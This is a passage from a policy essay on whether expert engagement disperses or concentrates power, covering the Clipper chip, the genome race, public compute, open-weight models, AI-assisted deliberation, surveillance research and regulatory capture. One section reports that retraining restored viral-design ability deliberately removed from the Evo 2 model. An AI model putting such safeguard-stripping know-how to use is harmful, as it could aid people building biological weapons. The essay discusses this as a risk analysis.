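Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, then found a way round it. AT&T was the only company to make a full product using the system. The National Security Agency (NSA) had given Blaze a related device to experiment with and agreed that he could publish the results. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), he recalls asking what stopped a user from encrypting a call without sending a usable copy of the key. The main safeguard was the 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until the chip accepted one. The call would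 then have strong encryption, and the field would be useless to the police.

The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page. Some AT&T executives could not understand why their own laboratory would publish it, but Blaze's managers defended him. NIST (1994), the government standards agency that was to hold half of each key, insisted that the chip still met its "basic design objective".

### Research or business pressure?

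Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the "final death blow" for the Clipper chip. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, conclude that business pressure ended key escrow as a whole. They interviewed 11 people close to the policy, including former officials, NSA staff, campaigners and executives, and none named Blaze's work as the decisive cause.

The two accounts are partly about different things. The original chip was in serious trouble by the end of 1994, but until about 1997 the government kept proposing versions in which private companies would hold the keys. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the scheme's end. He also thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because it needed expensive hardware when software could encrypt almost for free, and because a database of everyone's keys would attract thieves.

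| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Blaze's flaw | The original chip faded soon afterwards | The government kept pursuing key escrow for three more years |
| Free encryption software | Philip Zimmermann's PGP, released in 1991, spread worldwide despite the export rules | It was so hard to use that few people did |
| Court rulings that computer code is protected speech | An NSA technical director called them the "main driver" | An official who co-chaired the government's encryption committee said policy briefings never mentioned them |
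| Industry lobbying | Several officials called it the strongest influence | The same NSA director saw little of it |

Industry lobbying is the best-supported explanation, but 11 people's memories of events 25 years earlier are limited evidence. Only about a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached agreed to talk, and one of the 11 had run RSA's company and lobbied for the result himself. Another interviewee was Bruce Schneier, whose essay with Sanders argues for engagement. He had signed a 1994 letter against the chip, yet he played down the importance of both PGP and the lawsuits.

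Companies argued that foreigners would buy other countries' encryption products if the US government held the keys to American ones. This was persuasive because those products already existed. A 1993 industry study had counted 143 of them, against 133 American ones. In 1997 the OECD declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it, which ended the prospect of a worldwide system. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and removed nearly all restrictions on retail products in 1999.

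Those foreign products depended on two decades of published research. Cryptographers therefore had far more effect by publishing methods that any competent company in Germany or Israel could use than by telling officials that key escrow was insecure, which had little effect. Business pressure probably determined when the controls ended, but without the public science, American companies would have had fewer competitors to point to. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that Silicon Valley and privacy groups usually win when they campaign together, and that privacy groups are much weaker alone.

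### Who gained from free encryption

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, thinks the victory mostly benefited companies. In her talk *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024), she points out that in 1997 the Clinton administration endorsed advertising as a way to pay for the internet and put no limits on surveillance by companies. Firms quickly encrypted credit-card payments, but large email providers did not make private messaging a standard feature. The companies kept the power to decide whose privacy to protect, and the government could go to them for the data they collected.

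Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had sued over the export rules, asks on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) how keeping those rules would have reduced corporate surveillance. He notes that internet commerce was already booming by 1999. This is a good objection to any suggestion that freeing encryption caused the surveillance, since a company can record what its customers do whether or not it encrypts the records. But it doesn't answer most of Whittaker's argument, because encryption protects a message on its way to a company's computers and doesn't limit what the company does with it afterwards.

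Blaze explains that encryption prevents governments from intercepting everyone's traffic wholesale but does little to stop police from investigating one suspect, whose phone or computer usually holds the same messages unencrypted. Police encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps listed in the US government's wiretap report for 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Making mass surveillance harder while leaving targeted warrants workable is close to ideal for anyone worried about concentrated power. But the NSA responded by secretly weakening commercial products and seeking access through the companies, so the gain was only partial.

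### The genome race

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, began in 1990. In February 1996 about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda and agreed to put new DNA sequences online immediately and not to patent them, according to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*. The project later required laboratories to release their data within a day.

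*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily release of human DNA sequences to biologists who studied a tiny worm and had long shared unfinished data to coordinate their work and catch errors. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, persuaded the Human Genome Project to adopt the practice, with the support of the US National Institutes of Health and Britain's Wellcome Trust, which together paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing. Germany, France and Japan had policies that conflicted with the Bermuda rules and had to make exceptions to stay in the project. As with the Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA, scientists could hold one another to the rules because a few funders paid for nearly all the work.

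In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome within three years. The public project moved its deadline forward to 2003 and promised a draft before then. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera let academics use its data free for non-commercial research, but drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone developing a product had to negotiate a licence. Celera lost control over each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced them all.

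This gave economists an unusual chance to measure the harm from private control. Heidi Williams studied it in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), which the Journal of Political Economy published in 2013. She identified 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced at first, about 6 percent of those known, and compared them with genes that the public project had sequenced in the same year.

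| By 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average scientific publications since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the public project deliberately targeted some medically important genes, which would have attracted more research anyway. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap shrank to roughly 20 to 30 percent.

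She also compared research on each gene over time. Publications on a Celera gene rose in the first year after it became public and stayed higher. Finally, she compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that followed in 2003. Earlier research did not predict which group a gene would fall into, so the timing was close to random. The later group soon attracted as many new publications a year as the earlier one, but knowledge of which traits and diseases those genes affected remained about a year behind and apparently never caught up.

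Despite this result, Celera may have done more good than harm. Many observers credit the company with speeding up the public project, and earlier sequencing of the whole genome could easily outweigh slower research on 6 percent of it. The result also doesn't apply to every kind of private right. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had no important effect on later research on average. One possible reason is that a patent makes the sequence public, whereas Celera's contracts restricted the data itself.

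For two years, a company developing a test based on one of these genes needed Celera's permission. After that, companies no longer needed permission, and neither Celera nor a later government could restore the restriction. Few of the cases of expert influence produced such a lasting change. This one required a public institution with enough money to duplicate Celera's work and give the results away.

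### Public compute

Academics who want to do the same for AI face the problem that a data centre can't be copied. The usual proposal is public compute, meaning computing power that a public body provides to researchers or the public.

Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led California's working group, and her Stanford colleague John Etchemendy campaigned from 2019 for a national research cloud. Congress set up a task force to design one, and in January 2023 the task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot a year later, offering researchers computing time, data and models. This was quick progress for an expert proposal, but the resource was still a pilot at the start of 2026. The foundation had asked for bids to run a permanent operations centre, but a bill to establish the resource in law had stalled in Congress.

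The full plan would have cost about $430 million a year, enough public money for universities to audit models and train small ones, but not to build a rival to the leading labs. Microsoft alone planned to spend around $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, nearly 200 times as much. The pilot also relied on industry donations, including $30 million in computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Researchers using it to study those companies would therefore depend partly on their support.

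California's plan is at an earlier stage. SB 53 provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and to report by 1 January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. A government can withdraw public compute by leaving it out of the next budget, so it lacks the permanence that is the main advantage of releasing an algorithm or a genome.

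### Public models and open-weight models

A government can also pay once for a model and release it. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, a language model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. They released its parameters, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data, so outsiders can check what went into it. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens), that took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Apertus is useful for research and for public agencies that want to know what they are running, but it does not compete with the best commercial systems.

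Much stronger models are available from companies that publish only the parameters. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models without knowing how the companies trained them. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American models.

Even with that lag, open models protect users from being cut off. When the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, customers could only wait. No government could have withdrawn a model already on thousands of hard drives. But the protection fades as the model ages, and the next version depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to release their models openly. They could stop for commercial reasons, or because their government told them to.

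### An AI mediator

AI might also spread power through its uses, such as the AI-assisted deliberation that Schneier and Sanders praise. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the best-known experiment, in which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

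Small groups in Britain considered public policy questions, and each member privately wrote an opinion. A language model used the opinions to draft statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, much as a ranked-ballot election would, and showed the group the top-ranked statements. Members rated these and wrote criticisms of the winner. The first model then revised it, and the members voted again.

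For comparison, the researchers had a human participant act as mediator and write statements from the same opinions, with a bonus for doing it well. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, and independent judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. After the discussion, agreement within groups had risen by about 8 percentage points, which the researchers compared to four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly split question. The revised statements gave dissenters' criticisms more weight than the dissenters' share of the group. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

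The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional mediator. Its main practical appeal is its cost, because it could mediate for thousands of groups at once. However, the machine did not check facts, and a group can agree on something false.

Nobody in the experiment held any power. A ministry could run the same process, publish an agreeable statement and carry on as before. Deliberation becomes a check on power only if officials have to act on the result or explain publicly why they won't. A mediator that serves a whole country would also give its operator a new kind of influence, because small changes in training could favour one side's wording in every group. Releasing the model openly would help directly with this problem, because opponents could run it on the same opinions and see whether they got the same statement.

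### Does openness disperse power?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that open AI does much to weaken the large companies. *Open (for Business)* (2023) argues that "open" is often more of an aspiration or a marketing term than a technical description. They developed the argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024). Open-source software gives a programmer with a laptop nearly everything needed to change a program and compete with its maker, but AI needs resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

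| What a competitor needs | Does an open-weight release provide it? |
|---|---|
| A trained model | Yes |
| The training data | Rarely, though Apertus comes close |
| Computing power to run the model | No |
| Computing power to train a better one | No |
| A way to reach customers | No |

Openness can even strengthen the companies that control the missing items. In July 2026, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter supporting open-weight models. More than 270 had signed by early August. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft rents out data centres, so both gain when the model is free. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) predicts a two-tier industry in which customisable models are embedded everywhere but a few companies still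 own the most powerful systems and the infrastructure.

The critics are right about training, but running a model takes far less computing power. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model the size of Apertus needs about 35 gigabytes of memory, which a good desktop computer can provide. A trillion-parameter model, like some of the Chinese ones, needs about 500 gigabytes and a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. A hospital or a city could afford that, and could keep its records away from the model's developer and ignore the developer's price rises. It would still be buying Nvidia's chips, but a company has much less control over how a chip is used after selling it than over a model it runs on its own computers.

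Open models give a university, a city or a small company a way to leave a supplier, which also makes their complaints to that supplier more credible. Open models do much less for the billions of people who use whatever assistant comes with their phone. Whittaker described the same division in encryption, where the technology was free to everyone but companies still decided how most people would encounter it.

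### Arming the wrong people

Release is hard to reverse, which is both its main advantage and the main objection to it. A company can cut off a customer who uses its model to plan an attack, but it can't do so once it has published the parameters. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data so that the model would be less useful for designing them. James Black and colleagues showed in 2025 that further training on human viruses restored some of the missing ability.

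Officials made the same objection to encryption. Judging by Blaze's figures, their worst fears had not come true by 2010, although Baker maintains that criminals and terrorists now benefit from encryption as the NSA had warned. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a capable enough AI model could help one person harm thousands, whereas encryption mainly protects its users.

Whether to release a model's weights depends largely on how much risk the release adds. Because open-weight models trail the leading models by months, a dangerous ability should normally appear first in a model that its developer can still monitor and restrict. That gives governments and security teams some time to fix vulnerable software before everyone has the ability. But developing and distributing a vaccine against a new biological weapon may take longer than this lag. The case for withholding a model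 is therefore much stronger if it has one of a few dangerous abilities.

Governments can misuse open models too. An interior ministry that Anthropic or OpenAI refused to supply could download a Chinese open model and run it on its own servers. It would not be bound by a supplier's contract, and journalists could not shame a supplier into cutting it off. Using a model months behind the best ones would hardly matter, because sorting purchased location records into profiles of protesters does not require the most capable model.

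## How engagement can add to concentrated power

An interior ministry that downloads an open-weight model benefits from the work of people who may want nothing to do with the ministry. The methods researchers publish, the money they accept, the policy work they do for companies, and the warnings they give to governments can also strengthen the organisations they hoped to restrain.

### From vision papers to surveillance patents

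Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference to more than 23,000 patents that cited them, to find out how the research is used. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025.

Six researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. They found that 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents described extracting data about people, most often about their faces or bodies. Only 1 percent dealt solely with things other than people. The team also looked for designs that left people in control of all the data about them, and found none.

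For the full collection, the team searched each patent by computer for words such as "surveillance", "prison" and "pedestrian". A patent containing any word on the list counted as a surveillance patent, and a paper counted if at least one such patent cited it.

| | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Papers cited by any patent | 664 | 2,327 |
| Share cited by a surveillance patent | 50% | 79% |
| Number cited by a surveillance patent (calculated) | about 330 | about 1,840 |

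The number in the last row rose about 5.5-fold, mostly because the number of papers cited by patents of any kind grew 3.5-fold. The share going to surveillance rose about 1.6-fold.

A link in these data means that an inventor, a company or a patent examiner connected a paper to an invention. It doesn't show that anyone built the invention or sold it to a police force, or that the inventor needed that paper. The word list is also very broad. It includes "office", "hand" and "recommend", and a car that brakes for pedestrians would count as surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues checked a small sample of ten patents for each word and dropped the unreliable words, such as "store".

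Counting a paper when even one patent citing it contains a listed word inflates the share further. Roughly half of the patents contained a listed word. If each patent had an independent 50 percent chance of containing one, a paper cited by three patents would have an 87.5 percent chance of counting. The close reading avoids this problem and is better evidence that the field mostly studies people, though studying people covers much more than helping someone control them.

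Conference sponsorship is another clue to who wants the field's results. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) examined 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored three major conferences, and found military or surveillance ties for 44 percent. In one case, AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company, put up €2,000 in prizes for a 2020 contest to make face matching less biased by gender and skin colour, which attracted 151 participants. AnyVision's clients include the Israeli authorities, so it has an obvious use for software that works well on Arab faces, and researchers trying to make the technology fairer may have helped make it more useful for surveillance.

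Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that sponsorship doesn't prove that any particular research ended up in a weapon. They also describe research on landmine detection that NATO helped to fund. An army could use it to advance through a minefield, but it could also save farmers' lives, and a researcher who refused all military money would have given up both uses.

The best defence of vision researchers is that their methods have many good uses, and that one person's refusal would rarely keep a published method from the police. That is probably true of most individual papers, but it is less convincing as a defence of the field, because researchers who stay in it can choose what to build. The close reading found no sign that they were choosing designs that left people in control of their own data.

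### Who pays for the research

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented industry's growing share of AI research in *Science* in 2023. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* sets out their main figures:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who went to industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
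| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |

These figures are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and most of the rest were collaborations between the two. The developers of 80 of the 95 did not release their training code.

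Universities still produce most AI publications, with 68.1 percent of the total in 2024 against industry's 11.5 percent. (The industry figure isn't comparable with the earlier 38 percent, which covered only leading conferences and counted any paper with an industry co-author.) Academics therefore write most papers about AI, but they can't build the leading systems and often can't inspect them, partly because they lack computing power. Canada's national research computing platform could recently meet only a fifth of the demand for the chips used to train AI models.

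A company can influence research without asking anyone to falsify a result. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. The industry's research council said in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking. Lawyers rejected proposals that accepted nicotine was addictive, but the industry welcomed basic research on cancer. A biologist could do honest, useful work on cancer cells and still help the industry, which in 1990 showed a jury a list of the universities it had supported.

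Abdalla and Abdalla looked at computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58 percent) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. Funding information was missing for another 16, so the share among all 49 could be anywhere from 39 to 71 percent.

A comparison in the same tables weakens the parallel with tobacco. Among all AI professors at the four universities with known funding, 48 of 83 had received such money, also 58 percent. Companies therefore seem to have funded AI researchers generally, and there is no sign here that they singled out ethicists. The study also didn't measure whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones, and by its own account it cannot prove that the companies intended to influence anyone. Litigation eventually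 exposed the tobacco industry's internal memos, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

Some researchers have managed to criticise their funders, but they can do so only as long as the funder tolerates it. The MIT project that produced the figures on industry dominance takes money from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture. Timnit Gebru was working at Microsoft when Gender Shades exposed the errors in Microsoft's product. But she later lost a job co-leading Google's AI ethics team after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay by Schneier and Sanders, says she was dismissed for pointing out those risks.

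Abdalla and Abdalla favour cutting financial ties, or severely limiting them, because disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. That would make research harder while companies control the systems that critics need to study. Laws forcing companies to give outsiders access would help, and so would public compute, though the American pilot relies partly on donations from the same companies.

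### Influence over policy

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers policy toward its own interest and away from the public's. A company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them, and a bad rule that officials write without industry's help is not capture either.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society about how companies influence US policy. None of the people they approached worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers counted how many of the 17 interviews mentioned each channel:

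| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | They lobby, testify and comment on proposed rules |
| Academic capture | 10 | They fund or cultivate researchers and think tanks that officials listen to |
| Information management | 9 | They decide what officials learn about their products |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to people they admire |
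| Media capture | 7 | They influence the news coverage that officials and voters see |

Experts can contribute to several of these channels without lying or changing their views. Suppose a company sends its best biologist to brief legislators on the danger of AI-designed viruses. Everything the biologist says is accurate, but the briefing fills the hour, so nobody asks which police forces use the company's models. If enough briefings go this way, legislators may write a careful law about viruses and none about surveillance. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic accidents and leaves out lawful surveillance. This kind of agenda-setting would tend to produce such a law, but other explanations fit equally well.

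Information management means choosing which information officials see. A company might share its own safety tests but withhold its sales records and embarrassing results. An employee who prepared the tests may have done excellent work and never know what the company left out.

The counts show how many interviews raised a channel, not how much influence it has. The interviewer showed people a list of possible channels, which probably prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees, speaking in early 2024, did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would shut out competitors. One example they gave was industry pressure to raise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

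The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Companies evidently disagree about regulation, but a contest between two groups of wealthy AI investors and executives leaves out most of the people AI affects.

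In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of major AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances. Many involved companies shaping how people talked about AI, often by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics, but the count may not reflect how much influence companies had, because journalists report conflict more readily than routine cooperation and an attempt to influence a law may fail.

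Evidence from public comments on proposed federal rules is more reassuring. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. After accounting for comment length, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This suggests that companies were not swamping officials with technical material. But the study covers only public comments, and a company with good private access has less need to put its best arguments there. Tran and colleagues conclude only that comments alone are not a means of capture.

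Officials still need technical knowledge, and much of it is inside the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology firms, which have a stake in the answer. Excluding all company experts would produce worse rules, and Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is desirable. They recommend paying for expertise in government and civil society so that officials have someone else to ask. This is a good argument for engagement, mainly from outside the companies.

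### A Manhattan Project for AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He extended recent trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Huge numbers of copies could then automate AI research and soon produce systems far beyond human ability, which might give the first country to have them an overwhelming military advantage. He also argued that American labs guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal them. He concluded that no start-up could safely manage such powerful systems, and that the US government would end up running its own project, probably by 2027 or 2028.

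That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its leading recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. The commission proposed that the government give long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Pentagon give its highest priority to the supplies they needed. The plan would have given the state more control over AI while favouring the companies already ahead.

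It is unclear whether the essay led to the recommendation. The commission acted five months later, used a similar historical comparison and made a similar argument about China, and the essay had attracted a lot of attention in Washington. But the similarities could also arise if both drew on ideas already in circulation. A federal commission led by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, had described AI as a contest with China in 2021, and the economist Samuel Hammond had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in 2023. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that made the recommendation and an adviser to the head of Palantir, very likely saw China as a rival before the essay appeared.

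Better evidence would be an early draft without the proposal and a later one with it, or a commissioner's testimony that the essay had changed their mind. The essay probably made the idea more respectable, but without such evidence it would be an exaggeration to say that the essay caused the recommendation.

The proposal still shows how readers can take up a warning without its conditions. Aschenbrenner devoted much of the essay to security and to the difficulty of controlling systems smarter than people. The commission's recommendation kept the idea of a race but set no safety conditions. The physicists behind the Einstein–Szilard letter of 1939 had a similar experience.

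A warning can also serve the interests of the people who repeat it. Schneier and Sanders argue in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* that rules against misuse can protect large companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply, and that technologies considered vital to national defence tend to escape oversight. Experts may have their own interests too. Aschenbrenner started an investment firm focused on AI, and Yuri Ovchinnikov argued for Soviet biological weapons, which promised to bring money to a neglected science. Such interests are a reason to examine the proposed remedy separately from the danger, though they do not make the warning false.

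### The case for central control

Some people who dislike concentrated power think safety requires some of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that if a technology let small groups devastate civilisation, societies might survive only with much stronger policing and international control. Advanced AI might help someone make a biological weapon, and a defence that relies on everyone behaving well would eventually fail.

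Having fewer developers might be safer. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each developer of a dangerous system has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster through carelessness. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 40 percent with ten developers but 5 percent with one, and perhaps lower, because a developer with no rivals can take its time.

Now suppose each developer also has a 5 percent chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to seize power. If there are ten developers, the other nine might be able to stop that person, but if there is only one, nobody else has comparable systems to resist with. A single project therefore reduces the danger from accidents but makes the danger from its own leaders much worse, because they have exclusive access to its systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned about such exclusive access in their report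 on AI-enabled coups.

Unlike a central developer, a central regulator can set limits for several companies without running any of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still opposes having one. It predicts that AI companies will try to capture the regulator, and that groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and health-care providers, will put pressure on it. This is a reasonable concern, but Wei and colleagues found that experts were more worried about weak regulation, which can also result from having no regulator.

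The strongest case for central control therefore covers only narrow matters, such as securing the most dangerous models or stopping their release, with courts and legislators able to overrule whoever is in charge. It doesn't extend to letting the same officials decide what everyone may use AI for. Experts who recommend centralisation could say whether they mean the narrow kind or the broad kind, and put the checks in the same sentence as the programme, so that a commission would at least have to remove the checks deliberately.

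### How to tell when engagement is only lending legitimacy

The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016 with members from universities and charities, shows how engagement can fail. Some of its non-company members concluded that they had no power and that their presence mainly made the companies look responsible. The human rights group Access Now left after finding no evidence that the partnership had changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly.

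Invitations and acknowledgements are poor evidence of influence. In a study of 854 federal rules cited by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, partly to build a record that will stand up in court. An expert named in the final document may have helped the agency defend a decision it was never going to change.

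Several other signs should worry an adviser:

- The organisation asks for advice after it has signed the contract or announced the policy.
- It mentions its advisers in publicity, hearings or lawsuits more often than it can name something they changed.
- It accepts suggestions that cost it nothing and postpones every suggestion that would cost it a customer or some control.
- It chooses the questions, and the ones about who may use the technology never come up.
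- Advisers cannot see the relevant records, publish their disagreement or tell anyone outside when the organisation ignores them.
- Its concessions are promises that its managers can withdraw alone, as Google did with its pledges on weapons and surveillance.

None of these is conclusive. A company may ask late because it was disorganised, and an adviser may have prevented something worse that never became public. Influence can also be slow, as Carol Weiss found with research. A short run of failures means little if the adviser expected to succeed only rarely. If each recommendation has a 10 percent chance of adoption, there is about a 35 percent chance that the first ten will all be rejected, but only about a 4 percent chance that the first thirty will be.

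Advisers can make the judgment easier by writing down at the start which decisions they hope to change, what evidence would show a change, and when they will check. They could also ask the organisation for permission to publish the result. An organisation that wants advice loses little by agreeing, while one that mainly wants to benefit from their reputation has a good reason to refuse.
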